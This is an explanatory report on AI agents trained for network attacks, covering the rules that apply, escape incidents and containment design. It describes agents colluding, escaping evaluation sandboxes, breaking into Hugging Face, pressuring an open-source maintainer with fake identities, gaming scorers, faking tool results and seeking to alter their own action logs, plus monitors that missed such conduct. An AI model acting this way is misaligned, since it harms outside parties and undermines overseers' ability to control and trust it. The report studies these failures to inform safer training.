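Governments can restrict a model most easily while a company controls access to it. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a gap in Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, and Anthropic brought the models back with a stronger filter for harmful requests (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. A government could not have stopped people using PrivEsc-LLM this way, because people who have downloaded a model keep their copies.

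Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, with or without AI. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply an article intending it to be used for such a crime, or believing that it is likely to be. The Act counts data as well as programs as articles, so it appears to cover attack recordings as well as model weights. Researchers who publish for verification and defence seem to be within the law, though a court might have to decide whether they believed criminal use was likely.

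Rules written for the largest models mostly don't cover small, specialized ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 4 billion parameters would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. Any danger PrivEsc-LLM poses comes from its attack training, which took about 50 hours of processor time and would add little to the total.

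## Containment and conduct: what can go wrong with the agent itself

An agent trained to attack networks can do unintended harm. It may reach systems outside its exercise, and its training may change how it behaves in other work. Agents went outside their exercises several times in 2026. Most of the evidence on how training changes behaviour in other work comes from experiments with other kinds of training data.

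### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

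The independent evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents involved were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it.

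Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents had worked out the hidden strings by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got the strings, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

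The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. A few refused to take part. METR's counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and often found its analysis unreliable.

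### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

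AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since Mythos 5 did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the moment before the attack with an edited summary of the model's earlier work, and a program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached a real system. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that attacking would harm somebody and was out of scope,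 but it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently.

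Newer models behave better in some tests and worse in others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a similar incident, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of replicas of that incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

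Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so deliberately. Martin thought all the cases lacked monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody had switched them on for those tests. But Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

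### Would the same thing happen in live training?

Both break-ins happened in evaluations, which do not change the model's weights. In online training, a successful cheat earns reward, and the resulting update makes the model more likely to cheat again.

Tasks that can't be solved within the rules make this worse. Suppose eight agents attempt such a task, and the scorer gives 1 point for the right string. If all eight follow the rules, they all fail and the model learns nothing from the group. If one breaks out and finds the answer, its attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so breaking out is the only thing the model can learn from the task.

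OpenAI's account suggests that something like this happened before July. The first unauthorised message dates from a training run in May, and unintended internet access followed two weeks later. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the later attack. It also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. METR did not investigate the training, so there is no independent check on this part of the account.

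Anthropic's records are more reassuring. After finding its own incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe. The kind of biased reasoning Mythos 5 had used to explain away real targets appeared in training, but it did not become more common as training went on. So online training does not inevitably lead to escapes, though it can clearly encourage the habits that lead to them.

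How far the July events apply to other agents also depends on the agent. The agents involved were very capable language models that had many hours to work and ran without some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A small policy that chooses among sixteen prepared actions in a simulator cannot invent an identity or write to a stranger.

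OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security. When it published its account in late August, its largest planned run was still on hold until it had more evidence that the safeguards worked and the models behaved well. It has built more barriers between risky workloads and the internet, and is investing in using its own models to continually test those barriers with simulated attacks. It also requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored when the model trains with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

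The continual testing may matter more than any rule against internet access, because in many training environments agents found internet access that OpenAI had not enabled. Isolation also has drawbacks. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download the tools they needed. A developer who closes the connection has to supply those tools another way, and an agent trained without the connection gets no practice at limiting itself to the parts of the internet it needs.

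### Can bad habits spread?

Training a model to do one objectionable thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

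One of their control experiments is especially relevant to attack training. Another copy of the model learned to write the same insecure code, but in response to users who said they needed it for a security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's purpose.

Others have since reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, at rates of up to 40% and in models as small as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers also produced it with reinforcement learning, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. But most of these tests measure answers to questions, and the rates vary a good deal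 with the model and the questions.

An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to the conditions of live practice. The researchers gave a model documents on how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tasks where it had never been rewarded for bad behaviour. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chat, but much of the problem remained in agentic tasks. Mythos 5 similarly gave acceptable answers while taking unacceptable actions.

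In that study, telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the spread to other behaviour by 75 to 90%, though the model cheated just as much. This fits the result with the security class, because permitted cheating gave the model weaker evidence about what sort of agent it was.

None of these experiments used recorded network attacks, and their results support opposite predictions about training on them. A recording in which an agent steals passwords from an unsuspecting company resembles the insecure code, while a recording of a penetration test that the client asked for is more like the code requested for a class. Many recordings name no client, so a model could learn either lesson from them. The recordings also include successful runs in which the agent cheated by finding the answer without carrying out an attack.

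The benchmark scores of Cyber-Zero, CTF-Dojo and PrivEsc-LLM count successful attacks, so they cannot show whether training on attacks makes a model behave badly in other work. A direct test would train one copy of a model on attacks with the client's permission stated, another on the same attacks with the permission removed, and a third on ordinary computing tasks of similar length. Researchers would compare all three on work unrelated to security. This work must include long tasks with tools, since a model can pass a questionnaire and still behave badly when it acts.

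Some indirect evidence suggests that training methods shape this kind of conduct. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It suspects that the details of each developer's training matter substantially.

### Permission is not a property of the network

On the invented office network, the agent is allowed to attack every machine it can reach. It loses points for wasted steps and earns points for reaching Vault, but nothing in its observations or rewards represents permission. The simulator that Li and colleagues built from recordings gives an extra penalty for actions the agent is unable to carry out, but not for actions it is forbidden to take. An agent trained under such rules has no chance to learn that some machines it can reach may be off limits. If every reachable machine was a target in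 training, the correct policy is to attack whatever it can reach.

Language models learn some idea of permission in earlier training, but they can still take the same shortcut. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt named a fictional target and did not state which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach with the right name was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

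No amount of scanning reveals who has agreed to be attacked. Suppose Desk can also reach Courier, a server that belongs to a delivery firm. Courier looks the same whether or not the firm has signed a contract with the testers. The permission therefore has to be part of what the policy observes:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t,\sigma)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, as before, and $\sigma$ is a statement of what the agent may touch. Adding $\sigma$ to the recordings isn't enough, because if Courier is always off limits in the data, the model can learn to avoid machines called Courier and ignore $\sigma$. The same network must appear with different permissions, so that the agent has to read $\sigma$ to know what to do. The recordings also need to include chances to break the rules, such as a working login for Courier that the agent finds and doesn't use.

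The reward needs similar care. Suppose each action costs 1 point and reaching Vault earns 100. The authorised route takes four actions, and a shortcut through Courier takes three. A check notices an attempt that leaves the permitted scope with probability $q$ and charges it $K$ points, so the expected reward becomes

$$J_K(\pi)=J(\pi)-qK\,P_\pi(\text{attempt leaves scope}).$$

If the check catches half of these attempts and charges 10 points, the expected penalty is 5:

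| Choice | Authorised route open | Authorised route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in scope | 96 | 0, by stopping at once |
| Use Courier, no penalty | 97 | 97 |
| Use Courier, expected penalty of 5 | 92 | 92 |

This small penalty is enough to keep the agent within the rules when the authorised route is open. But if that route is closed, the agent does much better by breaking the rules, and the penalty would have to exceed 194 points to change that. A penalty tuned on solvable exercises can therefore fail on the kind of task that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

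Another way is to reward the agent for stopping. If a correct report that no authorised route exists earned 95 points, the agent would choose it over Courier even with the small penalty. OpenAI is extending its training in this direction, with graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The grader has to know which tasks are broken, or agents will collect the points by giving up on hard ones. A program that generated the network can tell whether a task is broken, but this is much harder for real software. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

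An agent can also avoid the penalty by making $q$ smaller. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions. The target of the deception was the automated scorer and, as far as METR could see, not people. A scope check that relied on the same record would be just as vulnerable. Comparing the permitted list with a connection log that the agent can't alter would be safer. It would also avoid relying on a language model to establish that something never happened, which was difficult for the judges in *PentestJudge*.

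Even a clear statement of scope becomes less effective over a long attempt. Anthropic replayed points in the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, 55% after one further turn of its own activity, 45% after two and 40% after three. The incidents Anthropic studied lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so training on short exercises would miss the problem. OpenAI is building longer exercises in which agents have to keep to their original permissions after finding exposed credentials or meeting persuasive peers.

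If a small policy chooses its actions from a menu, the developer can delete Courier from that menu. A language model writes its own commands, so the equivalent barrier has to be in the network. That barrier doesn't replace training the agent to leave Courier alone. If attempts on Courier always fail during training, the agent learns that they are useless there, but it may still try the first gap it finds elsewhere.

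### Offline and online training compared

Offline training is better for containment, because a policy that takes no actions while it learns cannot leave the exercise. But if an agent makes the recordings on real software, it needs the same barriers as one that learns online.

Neither offline nor online training ensures good conduct by default. Betley and colleagues got their result through imitation, and Anthropic got its result through live practice. A filter that keeps every successful attempt can keep those that used an out-of-scope shortcut along with the good attacks. A developer can remove such cases before training, but this takes effort at scale, since the first pass of Anthropic's scan left 9.2 million transcripts for a model to review. The records can also be false. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one tool result that an agent had faked.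 These were small and obvious tests, but an offline learner could not check the real machine to find out what had happened.

Online training carries a greater risk of reinforcing a successful escape, but it can also better correct the agent's misconduct, because the agent encounters temptations that are not in the recordings and a grader can respond to what it does. An agent trained to imitate careful testers may never have seen a colleague's message urging it to go ahead. Anthropic found that adding more reinforcement learning environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence that such training can improve behaviour.

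It would be sensible to teach the attack steps first, from inspected recordings that state the permissions, and then practise restraint online in a simulation where no action reaches a real machine. Järviniemi and colleagues did this in their replays, where a program simulated every result. Models that recognise the simulation may behave well only there, so the later stages still need real software and a barrier that contains the model even if it misbehaves. AISI (2026) adopted the same principle for its own tests, which must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.
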